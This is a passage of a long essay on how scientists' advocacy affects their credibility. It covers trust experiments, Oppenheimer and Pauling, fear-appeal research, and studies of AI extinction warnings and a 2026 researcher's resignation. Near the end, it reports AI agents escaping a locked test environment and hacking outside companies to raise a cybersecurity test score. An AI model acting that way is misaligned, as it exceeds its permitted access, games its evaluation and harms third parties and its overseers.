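The real difference between the parties is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Alabrese and colleagues used only one tweet for each kind of scientist, so participants may have disliked what the strong Republican said more than his or her party. But the general pattern is clear, and it appeared again in a second sample of 2,000 people. Scientists expect this loss of trust and overestimate it. When the researchers asked 128 of them to predict the average loss, they guessed 30 per cent, but it was about 17 per cent.

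### Policies and parties

Most of these results make sense if people care more about whose side a scientist seems to be on than about whether the scientist wants something. When a scientist calls for emissions cuts, people can still believe that the evidence led the scientist to that position. An endorsement of Biden adds no information about viruses, but Trump supporters learn from it that the scientist is on the other side.

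This also helps to explain why Wilson could attack coal emissions, a partisan issue in 2014, without losing trust. Conservatives rated him lower whatever he said, perhaps because they already assumed that a climate scientist would want to limit emissions and so had less reason to react when he said it. Similarly, Zhang found that *Nature*'s endorsement did two to three times as much damage among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened.

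Policies and parties are hard to separate, though. Alabrese and colleagues also showed participants an economist who reported new research on how certain policies harmed migrants' health, but proposed nothing and supported no party. Republicans still found him 12 per cent less credible than an economist with a paper on economic theory, while Democrats found him 9 per cent more credible. Adding "proud patriot" or "advocate for equality" to his biography usually changed these figures by smaller amounts. On a subject that already divides the parties, a scientist can lose trust just by reporting a finding, although staying out of party politics limits the loss.

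### Scientists who don't take their own advice

In the version where he argued for change, the Dutch professor also mentioned that he had taken the tiles out of his own garden. Some of his extra credibility may have come from that rather than from his views on policy.

In 2016, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber tested whether climate researchers' own carbon footprints affect their credibility. In two large online surveys, Americans read about a climate researcher who advised people to fly less, save energy at home or use public transport. Some learned that the researcher had a small carbon footprint, and others learned that it was large. Participants found the researchers with large footprints much less credible and were less willing to follow their advice. The effect was large even among people who thought climate change was important.

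People who can't check the science look for signs that the speaker believes it. A scientist who ignores a danger, such as a climate researcher who flies every week, seems not to believe in it, even though they may be right about what flying does to the climate. In a 2019 study, the same team found that a researcher's large carbon footprint also reduced support for the public policies they recommended. The damage was much smaller if the researcher had since reduced it, so a scientist can repair at least some of the harm.

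Climate scientists can fairly say that one person's flights make no measurable difference and that only governments can solve the problem. That defence is weaker for people who warn about something they are building themselves. The biologists who gave up work on mirror cells could cite that decision when they warned about the danger, but the heads of AI companies who signed the 2023 statement on AI risk were still building AI.

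### What happened to Oppenheimer

Experiments can measure what readers think of an invented scientist, but not professional consequences such as losing a job, as Robert Oppenheimer did. In October 1949 a committee he chaired advised the US Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman overruled it. Oppenheimer made part of his case publicly in *Foreign Affairs* in July 1953, comparing the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle and arguing that Americans should know more about the arms race.

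That November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission suspended his security clearance, and a three-man board questioned him and other witnesses in private for almost four weeks in April and May 1954. Edward Teller testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better and therefore trusted more. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commission agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, the day before his consulting contract ran out.

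Oppenheimer's loss of his security clearance in 1954 is a complicated example of punishment for advocacy, because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in secret, as an official adviser whose job was to give an opinion. The commission based its final ruling on his character and his Communist friends, not on his views about the bomb. The doubts about his character had some basis, since he admitted having lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the government had known most of this for years and had cleared him in 1947. It acted only after he had made powerful enemies over weapons policy. In 2022 the US energy secretary cancelled the 1954 decision because the process had been unfair.

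Oppenheimer lost his influence over policy, but there is little sign that other physicists stopped trusting him. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos protested against the decision to revoke his security clearance, and many physicists shunned Teller for years after he testified against him. Thirty years later, by contrast, some of the harshest criticism of Sagan's campaign about nuclear winter came from other scientists.

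### Pauling's petition

Linus Pauling, the chemist who explained much of what we know about how atoms bond, campaigned far more openly. In 1952 the State Department refused him a passport to attend a scientific meeting in London about his work on proteins, saying the trip would not be in the country's best interests. It gave him a limited passport that summer but kept making it difficult for him to travel until he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 and needed to go to Stockholm.

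In May 1957 Pauling drafted an appeal with the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon. They argued that every nuclear test spread radioactive material around the world and would cause more children to be born with serious defects, and they called for an international agreement to stop testing. About 2,000 American scientists signed within a few weeks. President Eisenhower told reporters that some of them seemed to be outside their own fields and that "it looks like almost an organized affair". In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a list of more than 9,000 signatories from over 40 countries, and the total later passed 11,000.

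In 1960, a Senate subcommittee on internal security subpoenaed Pauling and demanded the names of the people who had helped collect signatures for his petition. He handed over the signatures, which were already public, but refused to name the helpers because he thought they would suffer for it, even though he risked prison for contempt of Congress. The subcommittee called him back in October and dropped the matter after he refused again.

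The president and trustees of his own university, the California Institute of Technology, also put pressure on Pauling, and he gave up his post as head of chemistry in 1958. In October 1963 he won the Nobel Peace Prize, which *Life* magazine called "a weird insult from Norway", and he left the university soon afterwards.

The Nobel committee announced that prize on the day the Partial Test Ban Treaty came into force. Gunnar Jahn, the committee's chairman, suggested in his speech that there would have been no treaty yet if scientists had not kept warning people about nuclear tests. The dates show how hard this is to judge:

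| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1954 | Fallout from an American test in the Pacific sickens the crew of a Japanese fishing boat |
| April 1954 | India's prime minister calls for an end to testing |
| 1956 | Adlai Stevenson proposes a halt to hydrogen bomb tests during his campaign for president |
| January 1958 | Pauling delivers the petition |
| November 1958 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union begin an informal pause |
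| September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumes testing, and the United States soon follows |
| October 1962 | The Cuban Missile Crisis |
| August 1963 | The three governments sign the treaty |

Pauling's petition can't have started the movement, because people were arguing about fallout three years before he wrote it. It is more plausible that the petition contributed to the pause in testing, which began ten months later, but the governments had also arranged a meeting of experts in 1958 to study how to detect secret tests. That pause collapsed, and by 1963 there were other reasons to sign the test ban treaty, above all the missile crisis. Mothers' groups and other campaigners were also pressing Kennedy.

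The terms of the treaty don't show whether politicians were responding to people's fear of radioactive milk. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which spread fallout, and allowed them underground. Politicians responding to that fear would have chosen roughly these terms, but they would also have chosen them if fallout had never worried anyone, because the two sides could detect most explosions above ground from a distance and could not agree on inspections to check for small ones below it. The petition had asked for an end to all tests, and the United States carried out more of them after 1963 than before.

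The petition probably helped to make fallout a respectable worry, because critics could dismiss a pacifist's fears about radiation more easily than those of thousands of scientists. It probably also made a test ban more popular, and so made it easier for Kennedy to get the treaty through the Senate, which approved it by 80 votes to 19. But there is little evidence that the treaty would have failed without the petition.

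Pauling's scientific reputation survived his campaigning. His colleagues disagreed about how many people fallout would harm, but radiation regulators still generally assume, as he did, that even small doses carry some risk. He lost far more respect among scientists after 1970, when he promoted large doses of vitamin C against colds and cancer. Later trials failed to support most of his claims.

### How Americans see AI scientists

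Scientists who work on AI start with less public goodwill than Pauling had. Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and colleagues (2025) compared Americans' opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using national surveys from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Respondents judged, among other things, whether these scientists were credible, unbiased and prudent, and whether their work benefited people.

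Survey respondents viewed AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists, mainly because they saw them as less prudent. Many thought AI research was having unintended consequences. Attitudes did not improve between 2024 and 2025, which suggests that people weren't only reacting to something new. An AI scientist who warns of catastrophe is therefore confirming what many people already suspect about the field. They might give the scientist credit for admitting it, or ask why the field went ahead. The survey questions were about AI scientists as a group, so the results don't show whether people view those who warn differently from those who build AI.

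Republicans and Democrats disagreed less about AI scientists than about climate scientists, but that could change. In August 1988, two months after James Hansen's testimony, the Republican candidate for president, George H. W. Bush, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". The wide gap between the parties over climate change opened only later.

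## Does frightening people make them act?

Scientists who campaign also have to decide how frightening to be. Harold Urey set out to scare the readers of *Collier's* in 1946, and some of that fear may have led people to support building more bombs. A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat, and psychologists have argued for 70 years about whether such messages work. Most of their experiments concern dangers such as smoking or bad driving, which people can reduce for themselves.

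### A threat and something to do about it

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high-school students talks on tooth decay, some much more gruesome than others. The most frightening talk changed the students' habits least. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach described three ways people defend themselves against an alarming message. They stop paying attention, become hostile to the speaker, or avoid the subject by forgetting the message or playing down the danger.

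Later theories tried to explain why fear sometimes leads to action instead. As *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* recounts, Kim Witte combined several of them into the "extended parallel process model", now one of the most widely used. In this model, people who hear a frightening message make two judgements:

1. They judge the threat: how bad it would be, and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems small or remote, they ignore the message.
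2. If the threat seems real, they judge the remedy: whether it would work, and whether they could carry it out. Psychologists call this efficacy.

People who believe in both the threat and the remedy try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Those who believe in the threat but see no useful remedy try to control their fear instead, and *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes how they then resist the message.

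The ozone warning fit this model well. People worried about skin cancer could switch to a roll-on deodorant, and sales of CFC sprays fell sharply before the law changed. People worried about nuclear winter or AI can easily sign a petition or write to a politician, but doing so may seem pointless. If the model is right, warnings about these threats should produce a lot of denial.

The evidence supports the model's hopeful prediction better than its gloomy one. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2021; first published 2015), a meta-analysis, combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, the more frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who saw the more frightening message would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group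 about 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent if fear had no effect.

Messages worked better when they told people that the remedy was effective or within their power. In a 2009 experiment on giving up smoking, Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella found an effect of 0.81 standard deviations with strong statements of this kind and almost zero with weak ones. But a small 1987 experiment on exercise got its largest effect from a threat with no such statement. Messages without a remedy were weaker on average, but they did not backfire on average, as the stricter version of the theory predicts they would.

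Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire, meaning that they found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which the average effect was harmful. Some fear appeals probably do backfire, though, because the results varied far more than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve, a rough calculation from the published figures puts about a quarter of them below zero. Researchers can't yet predict which fear appeals will backfire.

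Making a message more frightening also seems to stop helping at some point. In the 21 samples that allowed comparison of a moderately frightening message with a very frightening one, the difference in effect was −0.05 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Scientists who replace "could kill millions" with "could kill everyone" may therefore be no more persuasive, even if the stronger claim is true.

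These experiments are an uncertain guide to catastrophe warnings. The average participant was under 23, and most of the studies measured what people thought or intended, not what they did. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and its fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Public health bodies still disagree about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American campaign group, thinks they do not work.

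### Gloomy climate messages

The best-known evidence that catastrophe warnings backfire comes from *Apocalypse Soon?*, a 2011 paper reporting two small experiments by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer at the University of California, Berkeley. Feinberg and Willer suspected that dire warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that people protect this belief by doubting the warnings.

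In the first experiment, 97 students rated statements such as "people get what they deserve" and then read an article about global warming. Every article began with the same facts from the IPCC, but half the students then read about apocalyptic consequences and half about possible solutions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows* reports that students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly in a just world.

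For the second experiment, Feinberg and Willer recruited 45 people online and tried to change how just the world seemed to them. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others unscrambled sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail", according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. Feinberg and Willer reported that dire messages made the first group more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

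The first experiment tested remedies at least as much as fear, because the less gloomy article also offered solutions. The samples were far too small. With about 48 students in each group, a simple comparison would miss an effect of 0.29 standard deviations, the average in the big meta-analysis, about 70 per cent of the time. When studies this small do find an effect, they tend to exaggerate it. Feinberg and Willer later called the original studies underpowered and proposed repeating them with 6,860 people (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*).

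Some findings in favour of fear have also been hard to replicate. A 2018 experiment found that a threatening message about climate change made young adults more worried and more inclined towards activism. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated it with the same materials and a similar sample in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, and found neither effect.

A much larger study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a gloomy message meant to arouse negative emotions. Compared with reading a literary passage, it raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 per cent, the largest effect in the study.

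Sharing a post takes only a few seconds, so the researchers also gave participants the option of a tedious task: searching up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The team paid for a real tree for each page a participant finished. None of the 11 approaches increased the number of trees, and the gloomy message appeared to reduce it.

Fear may not be why the gloomy message seemed to reduce tree planting, because three other approaches seemed to reduce it too. One of them, writing a letter to someone in a future generation, raised support for climate policy more than any other approach. These four approaches took participants the longest, so people may have run out of patience before they reached the tree-planting task. When the researchers allowed for the time each approach took, five of the other approaches increased planting, but the gloomy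 message did not.

The clearest sign of backfire was that the gloomy message reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was about 65 or lower on a 100-point scale. The average was about 86, so these people were a minority, but they are the ones it matters most to persuade. This result is less secure than the main ones because the researchers had not asked people what they believed beforehand and had to estimate it.

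Madalina Vlasceanu and Jay Van Bavel concluded, in a passage reprinted by Resilience, that gloom can make people feel helpless and discourage them from acting, yet also lead them to spread the word. Gloomy warnings may therefore suit a scientist who needs publicity more than volunteers. But it is also hard to get people to do something demanding with other kinds of messages. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known approaches on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes.

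### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

People who read or watch warnings about AI extinction raise their estimates of the danger, at least for a few minutes. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce such risks, showed news articles or videos to 500 American and Dutch adults. The group's paper, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, reports that their average estimate of the chance of extinction through AI within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. But there was no comparison group, because everyone saw a warning, and people asked the same question again straight afterwards can easily guess how they are expected to change their answer.

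Critics of extinction warnings worry that talk of a distant apocalypse distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*, then showed participants five headlines with their opening lines. Some people saw only stories about catastrophe, others saw only stories about present harms or benefits, and a comparison group saw none.

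The catastrophe stories raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they slightly raised it. In the second experiment, people who had read the stories rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the only sign that the stories distracted from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without correcting for the number of tests they could expect three or four to look significant by chance. With the correction, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

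People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read. Fabrizio Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

I find this convincing about readers but not about governments. People can rate two dangers as serious without giving anything up, but legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space. Critics mostly fear that talk of extinction will use up the attention of those institutions, and a survey of individuals can't test that. The ratings are also a little strange, because people judged that catastrophic outcomes would have about as much impact as present harms if they happened. Many of them may not have been picturing the death of everyone.

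### Which message would make you sign?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked instead which warnings would get people to do something. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. In October 2025 they showed them to 1,063 Americans, using a method called maximum difference scaling:

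1. Each person saw four of the messages, chosen at random.
2. The person picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to.
3. They did this 15 times, so each person saw each message about three times.
4. The researchers turned the choices into a score for each message and averaged the scores by theme.

Jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last. Extinction ranked last or second to last in most groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

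The method ranks messages well because people can't call all of them excellent, but it does not measure how many people would act. Suppose a message about jobs would get 12 people in a thousand to sign a petition, and one about extinction would get 11. If everyone sensed this small difference, jobs would win every comparison, even though the two messages would be almost equally useful to a campaign. Jobs could also rank first and extinction last whether all six themes were excellent or all six were useless.

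Three messages are also a small sample of what people might say about extinction. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero, the middle of the scale. Better writing might similarly improve extinction's score, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

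Even the winning theme may not produce much action. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the danger as political. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weakness of extinction messages partly by terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their own death become defensive and cling to what they already believe. They acknowledge that they inferred this from other subjects and did not test it. Health research offers little support for this explanation. In the fear-appeal meta-analysis, 89 of the 248 samples involved messages that mentioned death, but the results supported none of the three predictions Tannenbaum and colleagues took from the theory.

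Another of their explanations, that people engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives, seems more promising. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the one-sentence statement of 2023. In August 2025, when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old Californian had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them.

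They also have to explain *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they credit with changing public opinion. They say that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, and that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This is plausible, but they could have given the opposite explanation just as easily if the film had failed.

All four researchers work for campaigning or policy organisations and want the public to demand AI regulation. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they don't appear to have been looking for a reason to dismiss extinction. But they are also recommending a strategy, and their claim that extinction is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public goes further than their data. The experiment shows only that Americans found three messages about extinction less motivating than messages about jobs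 and children.

### An evening at Harvard

A short advertisement is a poor way to explain how AI might kill everyone, so a longer presentation might do better. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares speak at Harvard University. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, and he wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and questions from the audience.

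Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, if nobody got in the companies' way. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Newcomers moved the most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
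|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row is weak evidence because it covers only ten people, and 20 per cent of them is two people. Even if self-described experts were just as likely to move up as those who had heard a great deal, there would be an 8 per cent chance that none of the ten did. The experts also rated their own familiarity, and the survey asked about it only after the event, which might have changed how much people thought they had known.

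The audience was not typical. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no comparison group, and 40 people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the shift would look larger than it was. Soares was testing his own talk, and Kestin had moderated it. They discuss most of these problems but conclude that such an event can "meaningfully shift risk perceptions". It probably can for people curious enough to attend. Nobody checked what the audience thought a month later or whether any of them acted on it.

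### Believing it and ranking it

Changing what people believe may not be the main difficulty. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all voters held the belief without ranking AI that highly. These figures are enough to fill in the rest of a table, give or take a point for rounding:

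| | AI in their top two issues | AI not in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Think extinction through AI is likely | 2% | 25% |
| Don't think so | 4% | 69% |

Voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone were hardly more likely than other voters to rank it among their top two issues. About 7 per cent did, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of the others.

The headline's "don't care" goes too far, because each voter could choose only two issues and might have ranked AI third. But the gap between belief and salience matters for anyone who wants a law, because politicians can safely disappoint voters on an issue that decides few votes. The gap also explains how the 2023 statement could be popular without creating much pressure. In a comparison by Kestin and Soares, 70 per cent of American voters in a July 2023 poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.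 People can agree that many issues are priorities without having to rank them.

People who rejected the statement often objected to the priority it gave AI. In 2023, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted their reasons. The most common, at 36 per cent, was that other problems such as climate change mattered more, while 23.4 per cent denied that AI would cause extinction and 21.6 per cent said it wasn't a threat yet. Several resented the comparison with nuclear war. Scientists who respond with more evidence that extinction is possible may be addressing a doubt that most of these people didn't raise.

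People can quickly come to care more about a danger once it affects their lives. Lakshya Jain compared AI to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Voters couldn't respond to extinction after experiencing it, but Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about lesser harms from AI will lead to safety testing and independent audits that also guard against catastrophe. They admit that this anger might produce only age limits on chatbots.

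Their research and the June poll both came before September 2026, when a researcher's resignation brought talk of p(doom) into the mainstream news. That coverage weakens their argument that three years of extinction warnings had failed to hold the public's attention. It does not overturn their message test, because giving up a job shows sincerity in a way that a sentence on a screen can't. The news may also have persuaded some of the people who thought the danger was "not yet" real.

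To judge whether extinction warnings can mobilise people, researchers could track how many voters put AI among their top two issues, and whether those who fear extinction become much more likely than others to do so. Attention alone would not be enough evidence, and neither would a rise in the 27 per cent who think extinction likely, since so few of those voters treated AI as a leading issue in June. Researchers could also test whether extinction warnings work better when they give people something useful to do. None of these four AI studies made that comparison, although the health experiments suggest that giving people something useful to do could matter more than making the warning more frightening.

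## How have warnings of AI extinction been received?

Few of the people who warn of extinction through AI have given the public anything to do. They have mostly addressed companies and governments, and their requests have varied widely:

| Date | Who warned | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Signatories of the "pause letter" | A pause of at least six months in training AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model |
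| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, on leaving Google | No particular law; he wanted to speak freely about the risks |
| May 2023 | Signatories of the one-sentence statement | A global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war |
| May–June 2024 | Jan Leike and others who had left OpenAI | More work on safety, and protection for employees who speak out |
| September 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | An international halt to the race for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything |
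| October 2025 | Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence | A ban until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| July 2026 | Employees of the leading AI companies | Government help in developing ways to slow down |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, on leaving Anthropic | Coordination between companies, perhaps with a temporary ban on improving their models |

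The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised the pause letter, which drew more than 30,000 signatures. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but few signatories worked on the models they wanted to stop, and no leading company paused.

Three years later, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, which would have to carry out any pause, signed their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and develop faster than anyone could understand or control. No company wants to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for slowing everyone down together. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies also endorsed the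 letter.

The employees wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it yet. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported this correctly. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, misreported it as a call for a slowdown, much as reporters merged James Hansen's two claims in 1988.

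Yudkowsky and Soares asked for far more in their book, which was an instant bestseller. A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) listed admirers from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. Representative Brad Sherman had held up a copy of the book in Congress, but no government had adopted the halt Yudkowsky and Soares wanted.

### A resignation on X

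On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but kept going because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

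Some of Coxon's former colleagues then agreed with him in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend), as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent within a decade and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, added that the more senior employees were, the more worried they generally were. According to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN five days after the resignation that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

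Coxon left Anthropic after four months, but employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares (Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). Two more months might have been worth a great deal to him, because the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Giving up his shares is good evidence that he was sincere, though the sacrifice was not complete because he still owned shares in OpenAI.

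Jacob Coxon became famous overnight and had a Wikipedia article by the next day (Pearl, 2026, *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*). Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, complained that he had frightened people without telling them what to do about it. His thread did make a request, but it was to other researchers at the companies, whom he urged to "call for different conditions".

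Opponents soon looked into Coxon's past. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, found that Coxon had worried about AI before he worked on it. In 2022 he had reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, whose founders also fund Coefficient Giving, the foundation that supported the work on mirror life. Goertzel, an AI researcher, thinks Coxon's fears are sincere but that he timed his exit for effect, with help from an experienced network. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) went further, claiming on the word of unnamed sources that a public relations firm had booked his interviews, although he had denied working with outside organisations. Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, presented this claim as an exposé in the conservative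 outlet *RedState*.

Coxon certainly coordinated some of the publicity, since the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, regards this as normal for anyone leaving with a message, and doubts that Coxon or his allies expected the result. Carl Sagan's colleagues had also paid for a publicity campaign, which was not evidence about whether the smoke would rise. If Coxon did have a publicist and denied it, that would be a reason to trust his statements about himself less, but it would not affect the credibility of what Hubinger and Marks wrote under their own names.

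### Why did this one spread?

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's thread with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, after helping run its team on controlling superintelligence, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026.

| | Leike, 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
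| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million in two days | More than 100 million within days |
| Main message | Safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" | "The world is in peril" | AI could kill everyone by 2030 |
| Senior colleagues agreed in public | Partly | Not prominently | Yes |
| AI agents had recently hacked real companies | No | No | Yes |
| Most Americans opposed new data centres | No | Opinion was just turning | Yes |

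By 13 September, paddo had counted 169 million views, about 28 times Leike's total. X counts repeat views by the same person, so the number of people reached was smaller.

Paddo thinks the thread spread because insiders confirmed it, while people who left earlier had met with silence. Leike is a partial exception, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right that the company had "a lot more to do". But nobody running a safety team had answered Leike with a probability of everyone dying. The July letter is harder to explain this way, because more than a thousand insiders signed it and it caused much less stir. Coxon and Hubinger wrote about death, while the letter's signatories had written about "capability development" and "governance tools".

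The recent break-ins probably mattered as well. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also got into outside organisations' systems. Lambert argues that earlier warnings failed to catch on, but that by September the hacks and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics had made people more receptive. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, gives fear for jobs as another reason.

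Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 per cent of respondents opposed building them rapidly, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of 2026. People who already resent the industry may be quicker to share bad news about it. But higher electricity bills are not a reason to believe a warning of human extinction, and none of these polls measured whether the people who objected to data centres were the ones who believed Coxon.

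Coxon's thread already had more than 115 million views when Axios reported that he had given up his shares, so giving them up can't explain the thread's early spread. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, reached far fewer people, even though he had refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company and expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth.

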